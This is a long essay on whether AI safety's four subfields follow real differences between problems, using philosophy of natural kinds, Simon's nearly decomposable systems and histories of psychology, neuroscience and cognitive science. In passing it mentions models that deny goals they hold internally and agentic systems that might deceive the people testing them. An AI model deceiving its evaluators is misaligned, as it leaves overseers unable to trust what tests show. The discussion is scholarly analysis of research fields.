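# Do the Divisions Within AI Safety Research Follow Real Differences Between Problems, or Historical Accident?

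## The four subfields and the tests for a real boundary

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems cause harm and how people can prevent it. The work ranges from mathematics to experiments on existing models to drafting rules for companies, and researchers usually sort it into four subfields: interpretability, evaluations, governance and agent foundations. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that the boundaries of a discipline shape what researchers read, who they work with, and which experts politicians hear from. So it matters whether these boundaries follow differences between the problems or only reflect who happened to start and fund which institute.

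The four subfields leave out a good deal of AI safety research. Some researchers train models on human judgements of good and bad answers, some defend models against hostile inputs, and some look for ways to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. None of this work fits comfortably under the four labels, which suggests that the labels formed around groups of people rather than kinds of problem.

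### What each subfield does

Interpretability researchers explain a model's behaviour by examining what happens inside it. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, its activations, and transforms them layer by layer before it produces a word. Researchers typically ask questions such as whether a model that denies having a goal still represents that goal internally. To find out, they often train a probe, a small classifier that detects one property from the activations. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of research agendas, lists probes alongside steering vectors, which push the activations in a chosen direction, as tools for tasks like detecting hidden goals. Mechanistic interpretability, the stricter branch, requires causal evidence, so researchers alter an internal component and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts.

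People who work on evaluations measure what a model can do or tends to do, mostly by testing its behaviour. They might test whether a model will give a user working instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They usually produce a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and their evidence is the model's performance over many trials and settings. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 34 papers on capability evaluations, 13 on autonomy and 6 on weapons of mass destruction. It lists another 11 on situational and self-awareness, a topic that includes whether models understand their own internal states, which an interpretability researcher might reasonably claim as a question for their field too.

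Governance research studies the laws, institutions, company rules and agreements that shape how people build and use AI. For example, researchers ask whether a government should require a licence for using more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model, and how it would find out about unlicensed models. They answer with policy proposals, draft standards or auditing schemes, and support them with legal argument, the record of regulation in other industries, and judgement about who would comply.

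Agent foundations, the most abstract of the four subfields, is mathematical and conceptual research on what goals, beliefs and decisions are for an idealised agent. A typical topic is embedded agency, the problem of how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself and is too large for it to model in full. The research produces definitions and theorems. Researchers can settle a theorem by proving it, but they can only argue about whether a definition captures what people meant.

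Each of these labels can refer to a problem, a set of methods or a community, and people switch between the three meanings without noticing. "Interpretability" can mean the problem of understanding what happens inside a model, methods such as probes, steering and interventions on activations, or several hundred people who attend the same workshops and cite one another. A company engineer who has never met any of those people can use the methods without joining the community, for example by training a probe to detect users asking for malware.

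Harding and Kirk-Giannini define a field as a recognisably cohesive community of researchers inquiring into a subject, which is the ordinary usage and fits the word "subfield" well enough. But every community has founders, so showing that a particular person started a subfield with a particular donor's money proves very little about whether its problem is distinct. We need to test whether the boundary between two communities matches a boundary between two problems.

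A boundary is a joint if it follows a real difference between problems, so that people with another history would probably have drawn it too. A historical accident is a boundary that exists because of particular founders, funders and hiring decisions, and that could easily have been drawn elsewhere.

### What a joint could be

The word comes from Plato's *Phaedrus*. Socrates praises the skills of gathering scattered things under one idea and dividing them again "where the natural joints are" (in Harold North Fowler's 1914 translation), without breaking any part as a bad carver would. His example is two earlier speeches that both began with madness as a single thing and then divided it. One arrived at a kind of love that deserved blame, and the other at a divine kind. On this view, failing to join things that belong together is as much a mistake as dividing them in the wrong place, because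 gathering is half of the skill.

Philosophers still talk of carving nature at its joints. The essay *Plato's joints* compares how butchers and biologists take an animal apart, and concludes that the body has no single natural division into skeletal parts. The metaphor therefore needs a theory of what counts as a natural division.

The strictest theory takes the chemical elements as its model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) lists criteria that philosophers often propose for a natural kind, some of them contentious. Members of a kind should share natural properties and allow predictions about new cases. Kinds should form a hierarchy, so that if two overlap, one lies wholly inside the other. There should be no smooth transition between kinds, just as no atom has a number of protons between chlorine's seventeen and argon's eighteen.

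The subfields fail that standard. A study that uses a probe to find out whether a model recognises a test belongs to both interpretability and evaluations, and neither subfield contains the other. But biological species also fail, since one species shades into another over evolutionary time, and few biologists would conclude that the difference between a tortoise and an oak isn't real. The strict account is therefore not very informative about whether the subfields reflect real differences.

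Richard Boyd's *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (1991) gives an account for less tidy cases. It describes kinds called homeostatic property clusters, which consist of properties that tend to occur together and the mechanisms that cause this. For example, members of a sexually reproducing species share anatomy, physiology and behaviour, though imperfectly, and interbreeding keeps the shared features together. Some populations will fall between two species. Boyd thinks a definition should reflect this vagueness, because new species arise through intermediate populations that a sharper definition would hide.

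A category can also be partly natural and partly conventional. Boyd expects the definition of a gene to have few conventional features and the definition of a fish fork to be largely arbitrary. Legal marriage in New York State falls somewhere between them because it involves both consent, a psychological notion with explanatory value, and rules about who counts as properly ordained clergy.

For research subfields, the useful part of this is the mechanism that holds a cluster together. Interpretability researchers share tools, vocabulary, workshops and a taste in problems. The work itself may be the reason. Perhaps anyone who wants to know what activations mean ends up needing access to the model's weights, a fair amount of linear algebra and a way to intervene. In that case, the cluster reflects a real boundary between problems. If a network of mentors or one funder's grant category holds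 it together instead, the cluster is still a real social fact, but it is not evidence about how the problems divide.

Ian Hacking, whose criticism Boyd was answering, had argued that people respond to being classified, and that their response changes what there is to classify. This is a serious difficulty here. A young researcher who accepts the label "evals person" reads evals papers and applies for evals jobs, and ten years later the cluster is tighter than the problems required. Boyd replies that labels change the world only through ordinary causal mechanisms, and that the resulting kind can still support explanation and prediction. That seems right, but it defends the reality of the research community without showing that there is a real boundary between the problems. Hacking's argument is also a reason to be cautious about the clusters that computers find in citation data.

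In *Disorder*, Dupré (2025) rejects the assumption that there is one correct set of divisions to find. He restates the view he named promiscuous realism, which holds that every classification is relative to a purpose, that classifications often cut across one another, and that the kinds they pick out can all be real. For example, the wood that carpenters call cedar generally comes from the genus *Cedrus* in Europe, but in the United States it may come from a juniper or a species of cypress. A botanist would not group these trees together, but a carpenter who does will correctly predict how the wood resists rot. Biologists also disagree among themselves. Dupré cites estimates that they use more than two dozen concepts of species, some based on ancestry and others on ecology, physiology or genetics.

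The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* covers the same three accounts, illustrating the strict view with chemical elements, the cluster view with species, and promiscuous realism with psychiatric categories. Subfields are groupings of people and their questions, so they are probably more like psychiatric categories than elements.

### Simon's building

None of this gives a way to measure how separate two things are. Herbert Simon, who studied organisations, had supplied one decades earlier in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He asks the reader to imagine a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and each room is divided into cubicles by partitions that insulate poorly. At the start, the temperature varies from cubicle to cubicle. After several hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the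 same temperature, but the rooms still differ from one another. After several days, the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building.

The usual equation for heat flow describes the process. In a simple form, with equal cubicles, the temperature T of cubicle i changes as

dTᵢ/dt = Σⱼ rᵢⱼ (Tⱼ − Tᵢ)

where rᵢⱼ is the rate at which heat passes between cubicles i and j for each degree of difference. The coefficient is zero if the two share no wall, large if they share a partition, and small if a room wall lies between them. Anyone who writes the coefficients out as a table, with the cubicles of each room next to one another, will see blocks of large numbers along the diagonal and only zeros or small numbers everywhere else. Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable.

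The timescales can be very different. In an invented example, two rooms have two cubicles each, and r is 1 per hour inside a room and 0.01 per hour for the one pair of cubicles that touch across the room wall. After three hours, a temperature difference inside a room has almost vanished, while the difference between the rooms has shrunk by about 3 per cent. The difference between the rooms takes around 300 hours to shrink by 95 per cent.

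Simon concludes that each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only "in an aggregate way" in the long run. Once the cubicles in each room have reached nearly the same temperature, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building.

Both conclusions apply to research. Two problems can look independent for five years and still turn out to depend on each other over twenty, and most of AI safety is young enough for this to be a real concern. A summary figure from an evaluation team, such as a risk rating, can play the same role as the single thermometer. The boundary between the team and a regulator is a good one if the regulator can act on that figure without needing to know how the team chose its prompts to understand what it means.

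Simon extended the idea to offices, writing that departmental boundaries play much the same role as the walls. But employees of one department talk mostly to one another whether or not the company divided its departments sensibly, so little communication between two research communities may only show how the field was divided. The coefficients that matter here measure how much an advance on one problem changes what people can do about another. Separateness comes in degrees, because the number of systems that qualify depends on how small the coefficients across the walls have to be.

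### Four tests

None of these writers offers a test for whether a boundary between two subfields is real, and no agreed test exists. This report uses four rough tests of its own, which draw on ideas from Boyd, Dupré and Simon and can give conflicting results.

Two problems are separable, in the sense taken from Simon's building, if researchers could solve one while the other stays unsolved. The answer can differ by direction. Someone could presumably complete a theory of ideal decision-making without studying the internals of a language model, but it is less clear that anyone could establish what a model's goals are without a theory of what a goal is. On evaluations, Harding and Kirk-Giannini report that many researchers expect behavioural evidence to fall short as models become more agentic, because a system might deceive the people testing it. If those researchers are right, evaluators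 cannot finish their job without someone who studies the model's internals. Dependence in both directions would be strong evidence against a real boundary, but dependence in one direction is ordinary. Engineers rely on physics, and few people call the line between engineering and physics an accident.

The method test concerns skills and standards of proof. The validity of a theorem in agent foundations doesn't depend on how any existing model behaves, and no theorem can establish whether a licensing rule will survive in court. Differences this large are hard to attribute to hiring. Taken alone, though, this is probably the weakest test, because people often use very different methods on the same problem. A detective can find out whether a suspect was at home by questioning him or by checking his phone records. Testing a model's behaviour and reading its activations might likewise be two ways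 of studying one problem.

Another test is whether other founders would have drawn the same line. Nobody can rerun the field's early years, so the evidence has to be indirect. It includes whether groups with little contact arrived at the same division, whether the line moved when an institute or a funder changed its mind, and how older sciences split. A datable origin doesn't by itself show that a division is an accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Hacking's comparison of child abuse and satanic ritual abuse. Both ideas have a social history, but only the first refers to anything real. The idea of child abuse can be traced to paediatricians in Denver in 1961, and investigators found real cases. Reports of satanic ritual abuse led to an exhaustive investigation in Britain in the 1990s, and an independent commission concluded that the evidence substantiated none of the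 charges.

The last test, transfer, is whether results from one subfield stop being useful in another. Only failed attempts to use a result count as evidence of a real boundary. If evaluators ignore interpretability papers, they may have tried the tools and got nothing from them, or they may never have read the papers. One reported attempt to use a result in another subfield is therefore more informative than many cases in which nobody is known to have tried.

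A boundary looks real when the problems are separable, when results from one side lose their value on the other even after people try to apply them there, and when groups with different histories drew the same line. The opposite findings suggest a historical accident, as does a line that follows somebody's founding decision. Mixed results are likely, and real divisions may also exist where no current boundary runs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes weak conventionalism, the view that the classifications people actually use are unlikely to be natural ones, from strong conventionalism, the view that no natural divisions exist. Someone could hold the weak version about AI safety and still look for a better division.

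A line can also fail all four tests and still be worth keeping as a convention. Dupré defends such a convention in biology, a general taxonomy that assigns every organism to exactly one species. He thinks such a system cannot reflect a real structure of the living world, and he defends it on purely practical grounds. Someone who sees an orca eat a seal can record the event in words that other people can use. Subfield labels may be useful in a similar way. They help newcomers decide what to read first, reviewers decide which standard to apply, and funders find a few people competent to judge a proposal. Researchers on either side of a line can still exchange results without merging their subfields, in what the historian Peter Galison called a trading zone.

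The drawbacks of dividing the field are duplicated work and problems that nobody takes responsibility for. A division's survival is poor evidence that its benefits outweigh these drawbacks. Early choices persist because later choices build on them (path dependence), and a division can outlast its usefulness simply because it would be hard to change. A fair comparison is between the current division and another workable one, of which there are many.

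### Other ways to divide the same work

In about 2020, the AI researcher Andrew Critch wrote an overview that sorted ten research areas by the simplest social arrangement to which each applies, counting humans first and AI systems second. Agent foundations is zero/single, meaning no humans and one AI system. Interpretability is single/single, fairness is multi/single, and accountability is multi/multi. Evaluations and governance are not among the ten. Critch treats governance mainly as a source of demands that technical researchers can show to be feasible.

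He chose the axis because he thought that alignment work concentrated on one person and one system, that success there would not be enough to prevent human extinction, and that the more social areas were more neglected. His scores, which he called entirely subjective, fit these views only loosely. He gave interpretability and accountability 8 out of 10 each for helpfulness to existential safety, and gave agent foundations 3.

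Another scheme divides the research by the stage of a model's life. Theories of agency belong to design, before training. Data filtering and fine-tuning belong to training, content filters to deployment, and most law and policy to the longer period over which a society adjusts. Interpretability belongs to more than one stage. Researchers examine models during training, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini list interventions on a deployed model's activations, guided by interpretability work, among the ways to limit harm in use.

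*Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher, sorts work by research area, deliberately ignoring life stages, and acknowledges that some categories overlap. It places agent foundations beside formal verification and program synthesis, places mechanistic interpretability beside model editing and unlearning, and groups benchmarking with runtime monitoring and containment. Governance has no heading because the taxonomy covers only technical work.

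Harding and Kirk-Giannini group the research another way, into non-empirical work on harms, work on understanding current systems, and work on preventing or mitigating the harm those systems do. The table shows where the four subfields fall. The placement of agent foundations in the last column is an inference from the kind of theory Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe.

| Subfield | By humans and AI systems | By stage of a model's life | By technical area | By aim and evidence |
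|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | One human, one AI | Training and deployment | With model editing and unlearning | Understanding current systems |
| Evaluations | No entry | Training and deployment | With monitoring and containment | Understanding current systems |
| Governance | No entry (accountability: many humans, many AIs) | Society's longer adjustment | No entry | Split between non-empirical work and preventing harm |
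| Agent foundations | No humans, one AI | Design | With formal verification | Non-empirical work |

On the strict account of kinds, this variety is damaging because real kinds nest, and these schemes cut across one another. Dupré would reply that cross-cutting is normal and harmless, since a carpenter and a botanist can classify trees differently and both be right. Critch's scheme was meant to expose neglected areas and a taxonomy is meant to orient readers, but both can describe real features of the work.

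Chakravartty (2022), in *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism*, identifies a weakness in replies like this one. He argues that an account that makes serving human interests central to being a kind is compatible with conventionalism and incompatible with traditional realism. The schemes may also converge. Robert Wilson criticised promiscuous realism in the 1990s, and Dupré (1996), in *Promiscuous Realism*, answered that biologists might yet settle on a unique conception of species but that the evidence against it was stronger than Wilson allowed. AI safety has had far less time to settle than biology, so its handful of competing schemes is weaker evidence against convergence than biology's two dozen species concepts.

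Dupré's reply removes an objection to real boundaries, but it doesn't show that any exist, since a useless scheme can also have a purpose. Somewhat better evidence comes from boundaries that reappear in schemes with different purposes. Agent foundations and interpretability are separate in every column of the table, while interpretability and evaluations share a cell in two columns. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, an earlier edition of the annual survey, put interpretability and evaluations together under understanding existing models, but the 2025 edition gives evaluations their own heading. This suggests that the boundary around agent foundations is sturdier, though the evidence is thin because the people who draw up such schemes read one another's work.

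### What belongs to AI safety at all

Every scheme so far takes the field's outer boundary as given, but people dispute that boundary too. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn calls such disputes boundary-work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three conceptions of the field. Under the Safety Conception, which they defend, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the field exclusively or mainly concerns catastrophic harm from future systems. Under the Engineering Conception, the field is a branch of safety engineering, and a project belongs only insofar as it applies that discipline's methods.

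They accept that many researchers would endorse the Safety Conception if asked. But they object that, in practice, people in AI safety often treat work on algorithmic bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal or as somebody else's subject, even though that work plainly aims to reduce harm.

They argue that a boundary between ordinary and catastrophic harm separates problems with the same cause, since a language model produces both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because of the text in its training data. They add that central techniques, including interpretability, apply largely regardless of the kind of risk. On practical grounds, they argue that a community that ranks projects purely by the harm they can be expected to prevent should prevent more harm than one that sets some projects aside in advance. They also object to gatekeeping, because two papers could report similar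 experiments on present models and only the one that discusses future systems would count as safety research.

The argument from shared causes, which in effect applies the transfer test, is a good one, but it does not cover every harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves say that harms from autonomous, agentic AI have no analogue in traditional safety engineering, and it is not obvious that studying hate speech would help much with them.

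The practical comparison is weaker because it is nearly true by definition. A community that ranked every project correctly would do better than one working under an extra restriction. But real communities cannot rank every project, and a narrow remit may be what lets them judge any of them well. Some readers will worry that work on catastrophic risks would lose out. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that such work would keep its priority wherever it deserved it, but this again assumes that someone can compare the projects' merits.

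Like Harding and Kirk-Giannini, Critch uses "AI safety" broadly enough to include the safety of self-driving cars. But he wants "existential safety" to keep its own name and get direct attention, so that people do not confuse it with car safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue against any separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its label. Much of the disagreement depends on how well methods that work on ordinary harms would work on extreme ones, a factual question on which neither side has much evidence yet.

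How the field is defined also determines how much of each of the four subfields it includes. The Engineering Conception would exclude governance proposals such as licensing by computing power, and theoretical work on whether intelligent agents have reasons to seek power, which presumably covers most of agent foundations. It would still include most evaluations. Even the Safety Conception excludes a little governance research, because the question of who may legitimately hold power over AI is not naturally about harm. The Catastrophic Conception excludes a benchmark for racial bias but includes one for knowledge of biological weapons, although the same person could build both in the same week with the same code.

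## How psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science became fields, or failed to

Scholars in several countries have sometimes had much the same ideas at about the same time, but only one country has turned them into a discipline. Sociologists use such cases to separate how much the founding of a field depends on the problem it studies from how much it depends on jobs and money. Experimental psychology is the best-known case.

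### Psychology and the philosophy chairs

In the mid-nineteenth century, people in Germany, France and Britain were writing about sensation, memory and the association of ideas. Ben-David and Collins (1966), in *Social factors in the origins of a new science*, asked why this work became a lasting discipline first in Germany. They argued that the ideas behind a new science usually exist in several places for a long time, and that growth starts where people see them as a way to create a new occupation for themselves.

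Ben-David and Collins base their explanation on the job market in German universities. By the 1870s physiology was a prestigious laboratory science, but fairly young men held most of its chairs, and an able assistant could wait decades for a vacancy. Philosophy had more openings but less prestige. A physiologist who took a philosophy chair got a post but lost standing, and he could regain some of it by bringing his experiments with him. Ben-David and Collins called this "role hybridization", in which a person moves into a different role, keeps the methods of the old one, and so creates a new kind of role.

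Wilhelm Wundt is their main example. He trained in medicine and worked for years as a physiologist in Heidelberg. He took a philosophy chair in Zurich in 1874 and another in Leipzig in 1875, where he opened his psychological laboratory in 1879. According to the historian of psychology John Greenwood, Wundt called the new discipline physiological psychology because he wanted to adopt physiology's experimental methods. He did not think that bodily processes must explain mental ones.

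Ben-David and Collins argue mainly by comparing countries. They traced who taught whom in each country and looked for conditions found together only in Germany. Physiologists and philosophers there both held academic posts, and it was easier to get a chair in philosophy than in physiology. Philosophy also had lower standing, which gave physiologists who moved into it a reason to keep their laboratory methods. In Britain, amateurs such as Francis Galton did much of the work, and they had no need for a new kind of professorship. In France, a successful scholar could move between subjects fairly freely without founding a discipline. The Americans came later and largely copied the German model.

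The design is clever, but it compares only a handful of countries, and they differed in many other ways, including how much their governments spent on laboratories. Anyone who already knows which country succeeded can probably find some set of conditions that only that country met.

In *Academic Politics in the History of Science* (1980), the historian Mitchell Ash calls it very doubtful that the explanation extends beyond Wundt. Carl Stumpf and Georg Elias Müller, who ran two of the other important German institutes, came from philosophy, so they had not moved there after losing hope of a chair in physiology. Ash also cites Kurt Danziger's work on other reasons for Wundt's own change of field. Ben-David later wrote that the German psychologists set out to revolutionise philosophy. Ash replies that Ben-David gave no evidence of this intention and did not say whether their bid for recognition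 succeeded.

Psychology grew only modestly at German-speaking universities after Wundt's move, which Ben-David and Collins called the start of the field's "take-off into sustained growth". Wundt counted seventeen assistants up to 1909. Ash traces five of them to teaching posts in Leipzig, four to posts abroad and only three to permanent positions at other German-speaking universities. The rest apparently left psychology. Stumpf's institute in Berlin produced about eleven psychologists in twenty-seven years. If there was a take-off, much of it happened in America, where Wundt's former students set up laboratories like his.

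Not all German psychologists wanted a separate discipline either. In 1913, 107 philosophers signed a public statement against giving any more philosophy chairs to experimental psychologists, but Wundt published a pamphlet the same year arguing that psychology should stay with philosophy. Germany did not introduce a national diploma in psychology until 1941, sixty-two years after the Leipzig laboratory opened.

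In *The System of Professions* (1988), Andrew Abbott argued that occupations develop by competing for control of tasks, and that each tries to describe disputed tasks in ways that make its own kind of knowledge look best suited to them. In the 1913 quarrel, the disputed task was teaching and research about the mind, and control of it brought professorships.

Gieryn's boundary-work concerns the arguments people use in such contests. In the 1983 paper that introduced the term, his leading example was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who stressed science's practical use and reliance on observation when he compared it with religion, but stressed that scientists seek knowledge for its own sake when he compared it with engineering. Both descriptions were reasonable, and each suited the rival he was arguing against.

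The label "experimental psychology" was also in dispute, since the first German society to use it was, as Ash notes, devoted to psychical research. Wundt had to defend laboratory standards against the spiritualists while insisting to philosophers that his laboratory belonged to philosophy. His account of psychology's boundaries is therefore poor evidence of where its problems ended. The 107 philosophers' view is poor evidence too, because they had jobs at stake.

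### Neuroscience in the citation record

Neuroscience brought together anatomists, biochemists, neurologists and psychologists who already worked on the nervous system, mostly in separate departments. It has no single founder, and the best evidence of how it became a field comes from the references in journals.

In *Mapping change in large networks*, Rosvall and Bergstrom (2008) used about 35 million citations among more than 7,000 journals, covering 1997 to 2007. For each year, they counted citations to articles from the previous two years, leaving out citations from a journal to itself. In the resulting network, each link runs from one journal to another and is weighted by the number of citations.

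The method finds groups of journals by modelling a reader who moves from journal to journal by following citations at random. If biologists mostly cite biologists, the reader will stay among biology journals for a long time before leaving. The method then searches for the shortest code that could record the reader's path. Telephone numbers work similarly. Numbers within an area can be short because other areas reuse them, but a call to another area needs an area code. Grouping journals shortens the code only if the reader mostly stays within groups, just as dividing a country into areas saves digits only if most calls are local.

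For a given division into groups, the average number of bits needed to record one step is

L = q·H(between) + Σᵢ pᵢ·H(withinᵢ)

Here q is the chance that the reader changes groups at any step, and H(between) is the average length of a group's code name. For each group i, pᵢ is the share of steps taken inside the group plus the rate at which the reader leaves it, since leaving also needs a code word. H(withinᵢ) is the average length of the code words for the group's journals and for leaving the group. The computer searches for the division that makes L smallest.

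In an invented example, a reader moves among eight journals and visits each equally often. Recording each step takes 3 bits, since three binary digits can name eight journals. Suppose the journals are then divided into two groups of four. If the reader changes group on one step in ten, a step takes an average of about 2.58 bits, so the division is worth having. If the reader changes group on every other step, the average rises to about 3.88 bits, and the method would treat all eight journals as one field. The division stops saving bits when the reader changes group on about one step in five.

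A computer will find some way to divide almost any network into groups, so Rosvall and Bergstrom needed to know which groups they could trust. There is only one network of scientific citations, so they couldn't compare results across many samples and made about 1,000 artificial copies of it. In each copy, they redrew the weight of every link at random from a Poisson distribution with the real weight as its average, so a link of 100 citations would usually be between 80 and 120. Then they ran the grouping method on every copy.

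They defined each group's core as the largest set of journals that stayed together in at least 95 per cent of the copies, measuring size by the reader's traffic rather than the number of titles. They counted a group as distinct if its core stayed apart from every other group's core in at least 95 per cent of the copies. They counted a change between two years only if it involved journals and groups that passed these tests.

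In 2001 the method found no separate field of neuroscience. It put 102 journals that would later belong to the field, including *Neuron* and *Nature Neuroscience*, in molecular and cell biology. It put 80 more in neurology and 36 in psychology. The assignments met the 95 per cent standard for 84 of the biology journals, 75 of the neurology journals and only 6 of the psychology journals. By 2003 the 102 journals were still in molecular and cell biology, but only 5 of their assignments met that standard. In 2005 the method grouped them with the neurology journals and some of the psychology journals in a distinct field, the fifth largest in science after molecular and cell biology, physics, chemistry and medicine.

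The fall from 84 to 5 is the most persuasive evidence here, because it shows the old tie weakening before it broke. The date of 2005 deserves less weight. A method that puts every journal in exactly one group makes gradual change look sudden, and Rosvall and Bergstrom themselves say that the integration had been under way since the 1950s. The Society for Neuroscience was founded in 1969, more than thirty years before citations between journals showed the field as a separate group. *Mapping change in higher-order networks with multilevel and overlapping communities* (2023) extends the diagrams to groups that nest or overlap, which would let a journal belong partly to neuroscience and partly to psychology.

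The test also covers only one source of error, random variation in the number of citations. It doesn't show whether a different way of finding groups would have given the same answer. *Interdisciplinarity at the Journal and Specialty Level* (2012) describes a program that draws similar diagrams but measures how alike two journals' citation patterns are, instead of following a wandering reader. Two methods that define a group differently can disagree even on perfect data.

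A later map suggests that the merger was less complete than it looked. *The landscape of biomedical research* places papers near others with similar text. Its 240,135 neuroscience papers form two main clusters, one on molecules and cells and the other on behaviour and cognition. This split is close to the old division between biology and psychology.

Abbott had described this pattern in *Chaos of Disciplines* (2001). He noticed that scholars who split over a distinction tend to split over it again within each camp. Sociologists, for example, divide into those who count and those who interpret, and those who count then disagree about how much to interpret their numbers. He called such distinctions fractal, after the shapes that look alike at every scale.

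*Scale-free identity* (2024), a study of how the science of social networks developed, adds that a distinction is fractal only if the group later revokes it, for example by taking in ideas it had once cast out. Neuroscience fits this requirement rather well, because biologists and psychologists dropped a boundary between their journals but kept a version of it between their papers. This also means that if a boundary is missing from one map, that doesn't show that the difference behind it has gone.

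### A model in which only collaboration matters

Citation flows show when a field forms but not why. A discovery may draw researchers together, or a field may grow as researchers meet and write papers with each other's friends. Sun, Kaur and colleagues (2012), in *Social Dynamics of Science*, built a computer model without discoveries to see how much of the formation of fields social ties could explain.

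The model starts with one author, one paper and one discipline. At each step somebody writes a new paper, and with a fixed probability that somebody is a newcomer. The first author finds collaborators by a random walk through the network of past coauthors. At each point the search stops with a fixed probability. Otherwise it moves from author i to author j with probability

Pᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ / Σₖ wᵢₖ

where wᵢⱼ is the number of papers the two have written together. Someone who has written three papers with Ben and one with Chloe will turn to Ben three times out of four. Old partners and partners of partners therefore get most of the invitations. The paper takes the discipline that most of its authors share as its main topic, and all of its authors then count as members of that discipline.

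Every so often the model checks whether a discipline should split or two should merge. The check uses modularity, which compares the collaboration inside groups with what chance would produce:

Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ [wᵢⱼ − sᵢsⱼ/2m] δ(gᵢ, gⱼ)

In this formula, sᵢ is author i's total number of collaborations, m is the total for the whole network, and δ is 1 when two authors belong to the same group and 0 when they don't. Suppose six people form two trios, everyone has written one paper with each member of their own trio, and a single paper links the trios. Six of the seven links, or 86 per cent, lie inside a trio, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Q is the difference, about 0.36. Keeping all six in one group gives a Q of zero, so the model would split them. If six papers linked the trios instead of one, splitting them would also give a Q of zero and gain nothing. The model merges two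 disciplines when this raises Q, but only if they already share an author.

Sun and colleagues compared their model's results with three real datasets: a library of nanotechnology papers, a service in which users tag scholars with disciplines, and a website for sharing bookmarks. They looked at six distributions, such as the number of authors per paper and the number of papers per discipline. The model matches the data closely on most of them, but it produces too many people who work in many disciplines at once. Sun and colleagues say they could correct this with one more parameter.

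The model shows that social ties, governed by a few rules, are enough to produce fields with realistic sizes and overlaps, so those patterns are not evidence that fields follow divisions in nature. An argument that a particular field formed around a discovery needs evidence of something the model does not produce.

Sun and colleagues go further and claim strong quantitative support for the key role of social interaction, but the evidence for that claim is thinner. They tuned three parameters separately to each dataset before comparing the model with the data. Many different processes produce the lopsided distributions they were matching, in which a few disciplines have most of the members. The model also defines a discipline as a group of collaborators, so it could hardly have shown that disciplines come from anything else. It doesn't include discoveries, so it cannot measure how much they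 matter.

Collaboration also may not be purely social. A biochemist may write a paper with a psychologist because they share a friend, or because neither can explain a memory disorder alone, and both papers look the same in the data. The coauthor network may therefore already reflect the structure of the problems. If so, a model that uses only the network hasn't excluded the problems' influence.

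*Knowledge evolution in physics research* tracks groups of American Physical Society journal papers that cite the same earlier work. Mergers were highly correlated with the connections between groups beforehand, roughly as Sun and colleagues assume. Splits were harder to predict and were only weakly related to a group's size or internal structure. The comparison is loose because these groups are based on shared references, not coauthorship, but it suggests that something besides the existing pattern of ties helps to split fields.

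*On Disciplinary Fragmentation and Scientific Progress* (Balietti, Mäs and Helbing, 2015) simulates scientists who respond to one another, to noise and to a signal from the correct answer. In the simulations, fragmentation into schools slowed progress, but progress had no effect on fragmentation. The simulated scientists are all trying to answer the same question, so the result applies to rival schools and is weak evidence about researchers who have divided different questions among themselves.

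### Cognitive science and the merger that stalled

Cognitive science acquired its institutions early. Artificial intelligence researchers and psychologists founded the journal *Cognitive Science* in 1977 and a society two years later. In 1978 a report for the Sloan Foundation, an American funder, listed six disciplines that made up the field: psychology, artificial intelligence, neuroscience, linguistics, philosophy and anthropology. It gave them the common objective of discovering how the mind represents and computes things and how the brain carries out these processes.

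Four decades later, Rafael Núñez and colleagues examined whether the six disciplines had become one field. *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science* (Bender, 2019) describes the four indicators they used. Two came from universities: the courses that cognitive science programmes require and the subjects in which the programmes' teachers had taken their doctorates. The other two came from the journal *Cognitive Science*: author affiliations for all 1,020 articles published since 2000, and the journal's citation links in 2000, 2007 and 2014.

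The universities agreed little on what a cognitive scientist should learn, and psychology dominated the journal. Anthropology had almost vanished. No programme required a course in it, none of the teachers had a doctorate in it, and almost none of the journal's authors or citations came from it. Núñez and colleagues concluded that cognitive science had begun as a multidisciplinary programme, in which several disciplines cooperate, but had failed to become an interdisciplinary one with a coherent core.

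Their standard for success came from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought that scientists in a healthy research programme share a hard core of assumptions and keep using it to make successful new predictions.

The society's other journal, *Topics in Cognitive Science*, published a set of replies, most of which accepted the description but rejected the verdict. Gentner (2019), in *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, agrees that psychology takes up too much of the field. In her own count of two issues per decade, psychologists' share of the authorship rose from about a quarter in 1978 to over half in 2008. She also reports a larger count by Richard Cooper, based on the fields authors named when they submitted papers, which could be more than one per paper.

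| Field named in submissions to *Cognitive Science* | 2002–2006 | 2015–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 78.0% | 70.7% |
| Linguistics | 21.3% | 25.2% |
| AI and computer science | 25.3% | 11.6% |

Psychology may have passed its peak, but the share from AI and computer science more than halved. That is a serious loss for cognitive science, whose central idea is that thinking is a kind of computation.

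Gentner denies that anyone had promised a merger. She wrote to two founders, Donald Norman and Allan Collins. Norman answered that he had never expected a single coherent view of cognition. Collins said he hadn't thought about it and had only wanted a journal for ideas that crossed between AI, psychology and computational linguistics. Cooper (2019) likewise argues in *Multidisciplinary Flux and Multiple Research Traditions Within Cognitive Science* that many early researchers never intended one coherent field.

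This evidence is useful but not strong. Gentner put her question to the founders forty years after the events and sent the critical article with it, and few people would reply that their life's project had failed. Another reply, *Missing the Forest for the Trees*, calls the field alive and well but accepts that it has not followed the path its founders anticipated, which is in tension with the idea that they had no path in mind.

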